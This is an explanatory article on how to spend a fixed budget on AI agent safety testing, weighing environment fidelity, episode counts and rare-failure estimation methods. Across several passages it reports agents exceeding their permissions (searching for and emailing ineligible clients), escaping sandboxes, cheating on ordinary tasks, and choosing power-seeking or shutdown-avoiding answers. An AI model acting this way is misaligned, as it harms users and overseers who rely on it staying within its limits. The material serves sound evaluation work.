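# Environment fidelity or more test episodes: how to spend a fixed budget in agent safety testing

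## What is being traded when a test budget is fixed?

An AI agent is a system that pursues a task through a series of actions. For example, a driving agent steers and brakes, and an agent built on a language model calls software tools to send emails, edit files or move money. To find out how safe an agent is, developers or outside evaluators run it many times in an artificial environment and count how often it does something harmful. The more closely that environment copies the real one, the longer it takes to build and the more it costs to run, so a fixed budget covers fewer runs and fewer kinds of situation.

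Suppose an evaluator wants to know how often an office assistant sends confidential records to the wrong person. One option is a thousand runs against simulated tools, where code accepts each email, records the recipient and returns a success message. The same money could buy fifty runs in a working copy of the company's real system, with its mail server, untidy address book and years of stored files. The thousand runs give a stable estimate of the error rate, but that rate may not match the one in the real system. The fifty runs test the assistant in the relevant conditions, but there are so few that the estimate could easily have come out twice as large. Baheri and Kochenderfer (2023), in *Joint Falsification and Fidelity Settings Optimization for Validation of Safety-Critical Systems*, describe the same tradeoff for self-driving cars, where accurate simulators are too expensive for exhaustive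 testing and cheaper ones can lead to false conclusions.

Most safety tests of language-model agents use relatively cheap environments. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, sort environments into five levels: recorded logs, tools imitated by a language model, isolated sandboxes with structured tool interfaces, containers that run real tools, and live systems. Of the 40 benchmarks in their main survey, 34 use sandboxes and only five use containers or live systems. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) shows how simple a cheap environment can be, since its tools update a state in memory, return synthetic observations and never contact a real service.

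### Episodes, scenarios and coverage

An episode is one run of the agent from a starting situation to an end point. A scenario is the starting situation and its conditions, such as the user's request, the contents of the mailbox and the rules in force. One scenario can produce many episodes, and with language-model agents these will differ because the underlying models are not deterministic (Mohammadi, Li and colleagues, *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents*, 2025). *BABA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that act on behalf of patients, has 47 scenarios, and each model attempts each one three times, giving 141 episodes per model. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (Maji and Ghose Chowdhury, 2026) used 824 episodes from 70 airline customer-service scenarios, and the agent never failed in 24 of those scenarios.

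The failure rate is the probability that an episode, drawn from a stated distribution of scenarios, ends in a defined failure. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, write it as an expectation:

P_fail = E[ 1{ f(x) ∉ ψ } ]

Here x stands for the disturbances that the environment applies during an episode, weighted by how likely they are in deployment. The course of events that follows is f(x), and ψ is the safety requirement. The indicator 1{…} equals one if the episode breaks the requirement and zero otherwise, so the failure rate is the indicator's long-run average.

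The evaluator chooses both the distribution and the requirement, and changing either can change the answer substantially. Voroshilov (2026), in *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, simulated a Hong Kong asset manager whose agent had to email quarterly results to eligible clients while a manager pressed it to reach more people. With the eligibility rules in its instructions, the agent searched for contacts outside the permitted group in all fifteen runs and emailed some of them in two of those runs. The failure rate is 100% if searching counts as failure, or 13% if only emailing does.

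Coverage is the share of the situations met in deployment that the tested scenarios represent. Repeating a scenario adds episodes without adding coverage. Corso and colleagues describe geometric measures of coverage, including the radius of the largest ball in the space of possible disturbances that contains no tested point. These measures work tolerably for a pedestrian's speed and distance. For an office agent, there is no obvious way to measure how much two mailboxes differ, so coverage rests largely on judgement about which kinds of situation to include.

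### What fidelity consists of

*Survey of Multifidelity Methods in Uncertainty Propagation, Inference, and Optimization* (Peherstorfer, Willcox and Gunzburger, 2018) defines a high-fidelity model as one with the accuracy the task requires. This definition suits agent testing well because it depends on the model's purpose. Fidelity here means how closely an environment reproduces the features of deployment that affect the agent's behaviour, and it has several parts that an evaluator can spend on more or less separately.

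For vehicles and robots, fidelity depends first on how the simulator models physics and sensors. Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026), in *SimFusion*, tested a driving system's emergency braking in two simulators. The accurate simulator models the car as a rigid body and produces laser-scanner data that the driving software has to interpret. The simpler one moves the car by a simplified steering model and gives the software the true positions of obstacles. A crash that begins with a misread scan therefore cannot occur in the simpler simulator, however many tests the evaluator runs. Fidelity also depends on the time step and the number of other road users. In the highway case of *Optimizing Falsification for Learning-Based Control Systems* (2024), the accurate simulator runs at a frequency of 15 and the simpler one at 11, and the accurate one has more cars on the road.

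For a language-model agent, the closest equivalent of physics is the behaviour of its tools and the data stored behind them. *MCP-Persona* (2026), a benchmark of agents in personal applications, separates the two. It took 50 recorded interactions with the workplace application Lark, rebuilt the stored data as it was before each one, and loaded that data into its simulator, so that any remaining difference from the real application came from the tools' logic. Simulated tools built from documentation alone returned generic error messages where the real server gives specific codes. An agent that uses error messages to choose its next step may well act differently in the simulator.

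Voroshilov's first sandbox had both kinds of fault. It ignored misspelled field names, so a search that the agent meant to narrow returned the entire database. It also kept its records in order of creation, so a widened search returned the fifty most compliant contacts, and the agent could not reach the forbidden ones whatever it tried. This caused no test to fail. Voroshilov found the ordering fault by looking for ways the sandbox might be protecting the agent. The audit invalidated six pilot runs and led to another 45 being discarded.

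The environment also includes other people and other agents. In the airline episodes a second language model plays the customer, and a real customer may be vaguer, ruder or more persistent. The environment also includes material that no instruction mentions. Voroshilov's document store held promotional slides for a new fund. Under pressure to make the emails livelier, the agent opened the slides in 17 of 20 runs but never used the promotional content in an email. Without the slides, the agent would have had no chance to use or decline that content.

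Not every kind of fidelity is worth paying for in every test. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) argues that when an agent is trained with a weather tool, whether the reported rain in Seattle is real matters less than whether the agent picks the right tool, passes the right city and date, and reads the answer correctly. Paying for real weather data would be a waste in a test of tool selection, but it might be worthwhile in a test of whether an agent cancels flights because of a doubtful forecast. *SAVME* (2023) offers a procedure for making such choices in simulators. It treats each fidelity setting as a separate choice and looks for a combination that reproduces the accurate simulator's verdicts within a cap on run time. The procedure assumes that the settings act independently, which seems doubtful for office software, where a flaw in the stored records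 may show only when a particular search tool exposes it.

### Three kinds of cost

The price of an environment is really three prices. Set-up cost buys the environment itself, once. Each scenario then has its own cost, since someone must write the situation, fill it with plausible data and define what counts as a failure. Finally, every episode uses machine time, model calls and some form of grading. With S scenarios and N episodes the total is

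budget = set-up + S × (cost per scenario) + N × (cost per episode)

At $1.44 an episode, the 141 episodes of *BABA-Bench* cost roughly $200 for one of the models tested, excluding the cost of writing the 47 scenarios. When scenarios are expensive to write and episodes are cheap to run, evaluators can save money by repeating each scenario, but the repeats share its peculiarities and don't test situations that the evaluator never wrote down.

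Set-up time per result depends on how many test campaigns use the same set-up. Sorokin and colleagues also built a method that uses both simulators, which first required 7.4 hours of running scenarios in the two side by side. Spread over six test campaigns, this raised the average time per confirmed failure from 44 to 62 seconds. If the full 7.4 hours had counted towards a single campaign, the average would have been about 150 seconds.

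The difference in speed between low-fidelity and high-fidelity environments also varies widely. An emergency-braking test ran only 1.8 times faster in the low-fidelity simulator, and a motorway lane-change test ran about four times faster. Li and colleagues cite about 15 minutes for ToolEmu, an early agent test in which a language model imitates the tools, and 8 hours for real sandboxes. An evaluator who assumes a large difference without measuring it may give up accuracy that would have taken little extra time.

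### Estimating a rate and finding failures

Corso and colleagues distinguish searching for a failure, which they call falsification, from estimating the probability of failure. The value of a test episode depends on which of these the tester is doing. To estimate a failure rate, a tester needs scenarios in the proportions that occur in deployment, or a correction for any difference, and learns as much from a pass as from a failure. A tester who is looking for failures so that developers can fix them gains little from another pass after the first hundred.

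In the airline data, an even schedule uses 34% of its episodes on scenarios that never fail. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury rightly count these episodes as waste for their purpose, which is to uncover as many consequential failures as possible. But an estimate of the failure rate has to include them, and would be too high if the evaluator dropped them. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury also say that spreading runs thinly over many scenarios can be the best way to estimate a mean, while concentrating runs is better for discovering failures.

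The effect of an inaccurate environment also depends on the aim of testing. In the braking test, Sorokin and colleagues gave each simulator three hours of automated search, then checked every reported failure in the accurate one. The less accurate simulator ran 663 tests on average and yielded 17 confirmed failures, while the accurate one ran 360 and yielded 76. The researchers sorted all the failures into groups, and the accurate simulator found failures in 60% of them, compared with 23% for the other. Running nearly twice as many tests did not make up for using an environment in which many of the failures do not happen. Part of the problem was the search itself, which generates new scenarios from the most dangerous ones found so far and is misdirected when the danger signal is wrong. The 76 failures in 360 tests are also not an estimate of how often the car would fail on the road, because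 the search favored dangerous scenarios throughout.

### Bias, variance and the size of the budget

When the aim is a rate, the trade has an exact form. Bias is the error that remains however many episodes the evaluator runs, here mostly the fault of the environment. Variance is the error due to chance, and it shrinks as episodes accumulate. The usual measure of total error combines them:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

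Let p be the true failure rate and q the failure rate in the test environment. After n independent episodes, the observed failure rate, used as an estimate of p, has bias q − p and variance q(1 − q)/n. The square root of its mean squared error gives a typical error in percentage points.

For example, an agent with a true failure rate of 2% might fail in 3% of episodes in a low-fidelity environment and 2% in an accurate one. Each episode uses 1 unit of budget in the low-fidelity environment and 20 units in the accurate one. A budget of 1,000 units allows 1,000 low-fidelity episodes, which give a squared bias of 0.01² = 0.0001, a variance of 0.03 × 0.97 / 1,000 = 0.000029, and a typical error of about 1.1 points. The same budget allows 50 accurate episodes, which give no bias, a variance of 0.02 × 0.98 / 50 = 0.00039, and a typical error of about 2.0 points. Those 50 episodes contain one failure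 on average, and each additional failure raises the estimate by two points. With this budget, the low-fidelity environment gives the better estimate despite its bias.

| Budget (units) | Cheap episodes | Typical error (points) | Accurate episodes | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.14 | 50 | 1.98 |
| 3,630 | 3,630 | 1.04 | 181 | 1.04 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 1.01 | 500 | 0.63 |
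| 100,000 | 100,000 | 1.00 | 5,000 | 0.20 |

The order reverses at about 3,630 units. More money reduces the variance in both environments but not the cheap one's bias, so the cheap estimate converges on the wrong value, 3%. With a small budget, chance causes most of the error, and a modest bias is worth accepting for many more episodes. *Bias-Variance Techniques for Monte Carlo Optimization* (2008) states the general rule that, on small samples, accepting a small bias often lowers the total error if it cuts the variance enough.

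The break-even budget is the difference between the two environments' values of (cost per episode × rate × (1 − rate)), divided by the squared bias. It is very sensitive to the bias. The cheap environment would be the better buy up to about 14,700 units if it showed a rate of 2.5%, but only up to about 880 if it showed 4%. The break-even budget also depends on the cost gap, and would be about 60 units if accurate episodes were only 1.8 times as expensive, as in the braking test.

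Fidelity can often be set at many levels, and any increase in the budget should then go partly to higher fidelity and partly to more episodes. Duffie and Glynn (1995), in *Efficient Monte Carlo Simulation of Security Prices*, worked out the split for financial simulations, where shorter time steps reduce the bias and more runs reduce the variance. In the simplest case, the bias is proportional to the step length h, the variance to 1/N, where N is the number of runs, and the cost to N/h. Minimising h² + 1/N at a fixed cost makes h inversely proportional to the cube root of the budget and N proportional to its two-thirds power. If the budget grows eightfold, the steps should be half as long and there should be four times as many runs.

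Squared error treats underestimates and overestimates alike. If the cheap environment had shown 1%, the typical error at 1,000 units would have been about the same, but an evaluator deciding whether to release the agent would be unlikely to consider the two mistakes equally serious. There is some reason to expect cheap environments to underestimate the failure rate. Li and colleagues report unsafe behaviour in 50 to 86% of vulnerable tasks in one benchmark with real tools, compared with a failure rate of 23.9% in one with imitated tools, though the benchmarks set different tasks, so the gap does not measure bias directly. Bias is less of a problem when comparing agents. If two agents take the same test and the environment shifts both rates equally, the shift cancels out of the difference, but somebody has to check that the shifts are equal.

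The problem with this calculation is that it assumes the bias is known. An evaluator can estimate the variance from the episodes already run, but a thousand low-fidelity episodes with closely matching results would not reveal that the true rate is 2% rather than 3%. This is Peherstorfer and colleagues' main objection to replacing an accurate model outright, since the error in the result is then typically unknown, and it is why they keep some accurate runs alongside the low-fidelity ones.

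## How many episodes does a rare failure demand?

When failures are rare, an evaluator needs a great many episodes to keep sampling error small, and the number needed determines how much of the budget is left for environment fidelity.

### A record with no failures

Suppose an agent finishes n independent episodes and never fails. If its true failure rate is p, a clean record has probability (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that the record leaves plausible, at the usual 95% level, is the one that makes this probability 5%:

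(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. After 300 episodes without a failure, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, and after 3,000, that it is below 1 in 1,000. If one episode fails, the 3 rises to about 4.7, and if two fail, it rises to 6.3.

An agent has to be much safer than the limit to pass such a test reliably. With a limit of 1 failure in 1,000 episodes, an agent whose true failure rate is half the limit has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 episodes without a failure. If its rate is a tenth of the limit, the chance is 74%. Passing may still not be very reassuring, because an agent that handles a million tasks a year could fail a thousand times and remain within the limit.

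### Measuring the rate

An evaluator who wants the rate itself, and not just a ceiling, needs far more episodes. The standard error of an observed rate is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. Dividing by p gives the relative error, which for small p is close to

relative error ≈ 1/√(np)

Since np is the expected number of failures, the relative precision depends on how many failures the evaluator sees, whatever the number of episodes. A relative standard error of 10% requires about 100 failures, or about 100,000 episodes at a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. A 95% interval that extends 10% either side of the estimate requires about 384 failures.

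| True failure rate | Clean episodes needed to put the rate below this level | Episodes for a relative error of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 100 million |

At $1.44 an episode, the price in *BABA-Bench*, 3,000 episodes cost about $4,300 and 100,000 cost $144,000.

The best-known calculation of this kind is in *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report on how many miles self-driving cars would have to be driven to show that they are safe. Traffic accidents in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. That would take a hundred cars about twelve and a half years, driving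 day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same hundred cars. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test driving alone and needed other methods, such as simulation. Their calculation assumes that the cars stay the same throughout, but a developer would replace the software many times in twelve years.

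### Telling two agents apart

How easily evaluators can tell whether a new model is safer than an old one depends on the size of the gap between them, as recent results from the AI company Anthropic show. In November 2026 it released Claude Mythos 5.2, which shares an underlying model with the more widely available Claude Fable 5.2 but has looser safeguards, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). One of Anthropic's tests measures how often an agent uses material from outside its sandbox, the closed-off computing environment in which it is supposed to work. *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates over more than 1,800 scenarios of 39% for the earlier Mythos 5, 3.1% for Mythos 5.2 and 3.3% for another recent model, Opus 5.5.

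For two models with failure rates p₁ and p₂, the number of independent episodes needed per model is approximately

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The factor 7.85 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% power, which means the evaluator would detect a real difference of the specified size four times in five. Telling 3.1% from 3.3% takes about 121,600 episodes per model. Telling 3.1% from 39% takes about 16 by the formula, or about 20 by an exact calculation. The second comparison takes an afternoon, but the first would cost about $175,000 per model at *BABA-Bench*'s price.

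With 1,800 episodes per model, the standard error of the difference between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 is about 0.6 points, three times the observed gap, so the results don't justify ranking one above the other. The same test can separate Mythos 5.2 from Sonnet 5.5, which used outside material in 5.1% of scenarios, because the gap between those two models is about three standard errors. A test of this size is also large enough to detect large differences in common events. In another of Anthropic's tests, which Pogorelec reports, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities and Opus 5.5 81.3%, a gap of about seven standard errors.

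Testing both models on the same scenarios reduces the number of episodes needed, because the difficulty of each scenario partly cancels out of the difference between their results. If the models fail in the same scenarios often enough for their results to have a correlation of 0.5, the number of episodes falls by half, from 121,600 to 60,800.

The evaluator can also stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. An ordinary significance test does not allow this, because checking it after every episode will eventually produce a false alarm. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for comparing two robot control policies that remains valid however often the evaluator checks it. A running score starts at 1. After each pair of trials, the evaluator multiplies it by 1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀), where r₁ and r₀ are the new and old policies' results on a scale from 0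 to 1, and ξ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends only on earlier trials. If the new policy is no better than the old one, the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the evaluator can stop when it does. With ξ set to 0.5, each pair in which only the new policy succeeds multiplies the score by 1.5, and eight such pairs in a row are enough.

This procedure needed up to 70% fewer trials than fixed-size tests on data from over 4,500 trials with real robots and 2,000 in accurate simulators. Some of the saving came from giving partial credit for unfinished tasks, which is risky in safety testing because an agent can have a better average score and still cause more serious failures. Early stopping helps most when the gap between models is wide. Even a 70% saving would leave about 36,000 episodes per model for the comparison of 3.1% with 3.3%.

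### Why repeats do not replace scenarios

All the figures so far assume that episodes are independent. Repeats of the same scenario are not independent, because they share whatever makes it easy or hard. If an agent completed all 141 episodes of *BABA-Bench* without a failure, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 2.1% on the failure rate. But those episodes come from 47 scenarios. If each scenario always produced the same result, there would be only 47 independent observations, and the bound would be about 6%.

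The same caution applies to scenarios that share parts. Siren, a test related to the one above, puts Claude agents in 26 deliberately weakened sandboxes. Faisal reports that it combines these with different tasks and pressures to make more than 1,700 scenarios. With about 65 scenarios per sandbox, even a correlation of 0.1 between results in the same sandbox would multiply the variance of the overall result by 1 + 64 × 0.1, or about 7.4. The 1,700 scenarios would then provide as much information as about 230 independent ones.

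Repeats are still worth buying when scenarios are expensive to write, and the best number follows from the costs. Let σ_b² be the variance between scenarios, which reflects how much their failure rates differ, and σ_w² the variance within a scenario, which reflects the chance variation from one repeat to the next. With S scenarios and R repeats of each, the variance of the estimated failure rate is

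σ_b²/S + σ_w²/(S × R)

More repeats shrink only the second term. Let c_s be the cost of a scenario and c_e the cost of an episode, so that the budget, after set-up, is S × (c_s + R × c_e). Substituting for S and minimising the variance over R gives

best R = √[(c_s/c_e) × (σ_w²/σ_b²)]

The size of the budget drops out. A richer evaluator should write more scenarios and repeat each one the same number of times.

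Suppose the agent fails half the time in a tenth of scenarios and never in the others, for an overall failure rate of 5%. The variance between scenarios is 0.0225 and the variance within them is 0.025. If a scenario costs $36 to write and an episode costs $1.44 to run, the best number of repeats per scenario is √(25 × 1.11), or about five. The table shows what an evaluator could do with $10,000.

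| Repeats per scenario | Scenarios | Episodes | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 267 | 267 | 1.33 |
| 5 | 231 | 1,155 | 1.09 |
| 20 | 154 | 3,080 | 1.24 |
| 50 | 92 | 4,600 | 1.58 |

On the same budget, running each scenario fifty times instead of five gives four times as many episodes but a worse estimate. The error changes slowly near the best number of repeats, so a rough estimate of the two variances is enough, and a small pilot can provide it. If a program can generate scenarios for about the price of an episode, the best number of repeats in this example falls to one, so the evaluator should use a new scenario for every episode.

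Gray Swan, an AI security company, publishes the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public ranking of AI models by how often their agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Each model's score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each variant of a scenario runs five times, and that scores in the December 2026 ranking range from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. That is enough testing to tell those two models apart, because the standard error for Gemini 3.8 Flash would be about 10 points even if the agent cheated in either all or none of the runs of each scenario.

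Smaller differences are harder to interpret. Each scenario contributes up to four points to the score, so an agent that cheats in a fifth of its runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 scores 0.8%. Adding one new scenario in which it always cheats would raise its score to 4.6%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0%. If it always cheated in two scenarios and never in the others, the standard error would be about 5.5 points, and more runs of the same scenarios would not reduce it. If it cheated in about 8% of runs in every scenario, the score would predict its behavior in new scenarios much more reliably. The 25 scenarios are enough to compare agents on those tasks but too few to estimate a rate of cheating for office or programming work in general.

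### Running the risky scenarios more often

Most episodes in a test of a rare failure are uneventful. Importance sampling reduces this waste by running risky scenarios more often than they occur in deployment and then reweighting the results. If a scenario x has probability p(x) in deployment and the evaluator selects it with probability q(x), each failure in that scenario counts with weight

w(x) = p(x)/q(x)

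The estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of the failed episodes, divided by the total number of episodes. It is unbiased if q gives nonzero probability to every scenario in which the agent can fail.

Suppose that 1% of the office assistant's requests involve two people with the same name and that the assistant emails the wrong one in 10% of those cases. If it never errs otherwise, its failure rate is 1 in 1,000. A thousand ordinary episodes would contain one failure on average, and the estimate's relative error would be about 100%. Suppose instead that the evaluator uses half of the thousand episodes to test requests with shared names. These produce about 50 failures, each with a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, so the estimate is 50 × 0.02/1,000, which is again 1 in 1,000. The relative error falls to about 14%. Ordinary sampling would need about 53,000 episodes to do as well.

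The method works because the evaluator already knows where the assistant fails, so its main danger is a second fault that nobody suspects. Suppose one request in 1,000 concerns a shared mailbox, and the assistant always sends those emails to the wrong person. The true failure rate is then 2 in 1,000. There is a 60% chance that the 500 episodes without shared names include no such request, in which case the evaluator reports 1 in 1,000 with a relative error of 14%. The evaluator would have no sign in the results that this estimate is half the true value. Devoting 95% of episodes to shared names lowers the calculated error to about 10% but raises the chance of missing the shared mailbox fault to 95%.

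In the even split, a single failure from the second fault, the one with the shared mailbox, has a weight of 0.99/0.5, or nearly 2, and adds about 2 in 1,000 to the estimate. An estimate that depends on one or two heavy weights is unreliable, so evaluators should report the largest weights along with the result. Evaluators commonly limit the weights by drawing a fixed share of episodes from the deployment distribution. If that share is one fifth, no weight can exceed five, but the shared mailbox would still appear in those episodes only about once per 5,000 episodes of the whole test.

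Importance sampling also requires knowing how often each situation occurs in deployment. For driving, traffic records provide this at least roughly. For a new office agent, the developer may have only a guess. If the guess is that shared names turn up in 1% of requests and the true figure is 3%, the estimate will be a third of what it should be.

### Finding the risky region automatically

The cross-entropy method automates the choice of which scenarios to favour, which the evaluator made by hand in the office example. The evaluator first runs a batch of scenarios drawn from the deployment distribution and scores each by how close it came to failure. For a driving agent, the score might be the smallest time to collision. The evaluator keeps the most dangerous tenth, fits a new distribution to them with the appropriate weights, and draws the next batch from it. After several rounds, the batches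 contain many failures, and the evaluator uses the last distribution for importance sampling.

*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) applied this to a complete driving system, including the neural networks that interpret its camera images, on a simulated motorway. The method estimated the probability of an accident 2 to 20 times faster than ordinary sampling in the same simulator.

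The main weakness is that the fitted distribution can miss a kind of failure. Suppose a car crashes either when another vehicle cuts in sharply or when a lorry ahead sheds its load. If most near-misses in the first batch involve cutting in, a distribution with a single peak will move towards those cases and away from shed loads. The final estimate then omits crashes caused by shed loads, but its calculated error is small because the remaining failures are consistent. Repeating the search from different starting points, or fitting a distribution with several peaks, makes this less likely.

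Multilevel splitting approaches a rare failure through a series of less rare events. The evaluator chooses levels of danger, runs a first batch, and keeps the episodes that pass the first level. New episodes then branch from those, either from a saved intermediate state or from a slightly altered scenario, and the evaluator counts how many of them pass the next level. The failure rate is the product of the proportions:

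P(failure) = P(level 1) × P(level 2 | level 1) × … × P(failure | last level)

If a failure requires passing through five levels, each with a probability of 1 in 10, the failure rate is 1 in 100,000. With 1,000 episodes per level, or 5,000 in total, the relative error is about 21% under ideal conditions. Ordinary sampling would need about 2.2 million episodes for the same precision, roughly 440 times as many. For a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, with three levels, the saving is only about twelvefold. The saving is larger for rarer failures, which explains much of the variation in published speed-ups.

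The levels must be steps on the way to the failure. For an office agent that leaks data, they might be searching beyond the list of permitted contacts, drafting an email to someone outside that list, and sending it. In Voroshilov's tests, all fifteen runs passed the first level and two ended with an email, so the steps differ greatly in difficulty. But an agent might also leak data by attaching a confidential file to an email for a permitted client. That episode would never reach the first level, so the evaluator would discard it as safe before the mistake occurred. Branching is practical for software agents because the evaluator can save the conversation and the tools' state and resume from there. But episodes that branch from the same ancestor resemble one another, so the real error is larger than the ideal calculation gives.

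*Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020) replaces the fixed levels with a gradual series of distributions that give more and more weight to failures. The method estimates the ratio between each distribution and the next, and uses the slope of the danger score to guide scenarios towards failures. This suits simulators in which a small change of position produces a small change in danger, but not tests that vary the wording of an email, where there is no such slope.

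Long episodes add another difficulty because the weights multiply. If an evaluator doubles the probability of a hostile manoeuvre at each of ten moments, an episode with all ten has a weight of 1/1,024, while other episodes may have very large weights. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) dealt with this by changing the surrounding traffic only at critical moments. They trained the other vehicles to behave dangerously, and removed from the training data all the moments when nothing could go wrong. They then tested a real automated car on physical tracks, surrounded by simulated traffic, and reported that evaluation was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than with ordinary traffic.

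Such speed-ups are measured against ordinary sampling of the same failures in the same traffic model, and they cannot make up for failures the search never reaches. Sinha, Nikdel and colleagues (2024) warn in *Rate-Informed Discovery via Bayesian Adaptive Multifidelity Sampling* that importance sampling is poor at finding new problems when it relies heavily on known ones. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely routes to failure but does not give a failure rate.

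### Forecasting failures that have not occurred

The methods above need at least some failures or near-failures. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) start from a test in which a language model has done nothing wrong, and ask whether it will misbehave when people send it a hundred times as many queries.

The elicitation probability of a query is the probability that the model's answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. This is a finer measure than pass or fail, because a model may refuse a dangerous request almost every time and still comply once in 10,000 attempts. Two queries that both look safe after one answer can therefore carry very different risks, and much of the danger in deployment comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities.

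The next step is to see how the highest values grow as the number of queries increases. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, implies that for many distributions the far tail of such scores has a simple form. The logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ falls along a straight line, aψ + b. The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. The score that one query in n should exceed is then

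ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a

and reversing the conversion gives the elicitation probability to expect from the worst of n queries.

As a simplified example with two points instead of ten, suppose that among 1,000 queries the tenth-highest elicitation probability is 1 in 10,000 and the highest is 1 in 1,000. The values of −log p are 9.2 and 6.9, so a tenfold step towards the extreme multiplies −log p by 0.75. The straight line implies that each further tenfold step does the same. The worst of 10,000 queries should then have a −log p of about 5.2, or an elicitation probability of 0.6%. For the worst of 100,000, the probability should be about 2%. A test of 1,000 queries with one answer each would probably have found no failures.

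Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities: the elicitation probability of the worst query, the share of queries above a chosen threshold, and the probability that at least one answer in the whole deployment is harmful. This last probability can be high even if no single query is very dangerous. With 90,000 queries, each with an elicitation probability of 1 in 100,000, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 59%.

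For the main experiment, the researchers had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all asking how to make it. They used 100, 500 or 1,000 of these queries to make forecasts for deployments of 10,000 to 90,000 queries, then compared the forecasts with the results on the remaining queries. They measured danger as the probability of one particular harmful answer, which they could calculate directly from the model being tested without generating text.

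The tail method's forecasts of the worst query were off by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, though 72% were within a factor of ten of the true value. That share rose to 86% when the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was off by an average of 2.4 powers of ten. Its forecasts were also too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the tail method, so it would more often lead a developer to release an unsafe model. For the share of queries above a threshold, the tail method's average error was about 0.8 powers of ten, compared with 3.3 to 4.0 for the bell curve.

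A second experiment came closer to the behaviour of agents. The researchers gave a model 100,000 sets of instructions, for jobs in areas such as sales or medicine, and asked it multiple-choice questions in which one answer meant seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Estimates of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average, against 0.12 for the bell curve. The case that matters most to a developer is the one in which no instructions in the test had made the misaligned answer more likely than the alternative. There, the error rose to 0.14 and the advantage over the bell curve shrank. Jones and colleagues caution that answers to such questions may not match what a model does when it is free to act.

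The forecasts were also tested on a budget problem, in which a tester looking for the most dangerous query can generate many with a cheap model or fewer with one that costs 10 to 100 times as much. Across 223 combinations of budget and price, the forecasts picked the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing whichever option was better more often. When one option's resulting risk was more than 100 times the other's, the forecasts were right 79% of the time, so they are useful mainly when the difference between the options is large.

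The main obstacle to using the method on agents is the number of episodes it requires. An agent's failure usually depends on many steps and on tool outputs, so the evaluator cannot compute its probability directly from the model and has to repeat the episode. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues estimated elicitation probabilities by repetition, with 100 answers per query and sometimes 500. Their predictions of whether the highest probability would exceed one half were correct 75% of the time. For an agent, 1,000 scenarios with 100 repeats each would require 100,000 episodes, as many as it takes to measure a rate of 1 in 1,000 directly. Jones and colleagues suggest abandoning queries early when they are unlikely to be among the most dangerous, which would save most of the repeats because the fit uses only the top ten.

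Relying on those ten values also makes the forecast sensitive to which queries happen to be sampled. A test of 1,000 queries will usually miss a fault that affects one query in 10,000, and if that fault works differently from the ones in the test, the line through the top ten values won't reflect it.

The method depends on test and deployment queries coming from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues ensured this by drawing both from the same pool, and they did not test what happens when the assumption fails. In practice, users find new purposes for a model, and attackers change their queries when the first ones do not work. The forecasts only extend a test to a larger number of queries of the same kind. If an evaluator tests an agent in a simplified mail system and forecasts the worst of 90,000 episodes, the forecast applies to that system and not necessarily to a real one.

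### A rate belongs to its environment

Every method in this section, from the rule of three to splitting, estimates the failure rate only in the environment where the episodes ran. In Anthropic's Siren test, the newest models reached outside their sandboxes in 21% to 32% of scenarios. With 1,700 independent episodes, the error due to chance would be about one point, but Faisal reports that removing text which gave the agent broad authority over its machine, or told it to search thoroughly, lowered the rate by 23 to 26 points in five of the six models. Naming the type of sandbox and listing six explicit rules about its boundary made every model at least 68% less likely to reach outside. Removing deadlines and warnings about the cost of failure changed the rate by six points at most.

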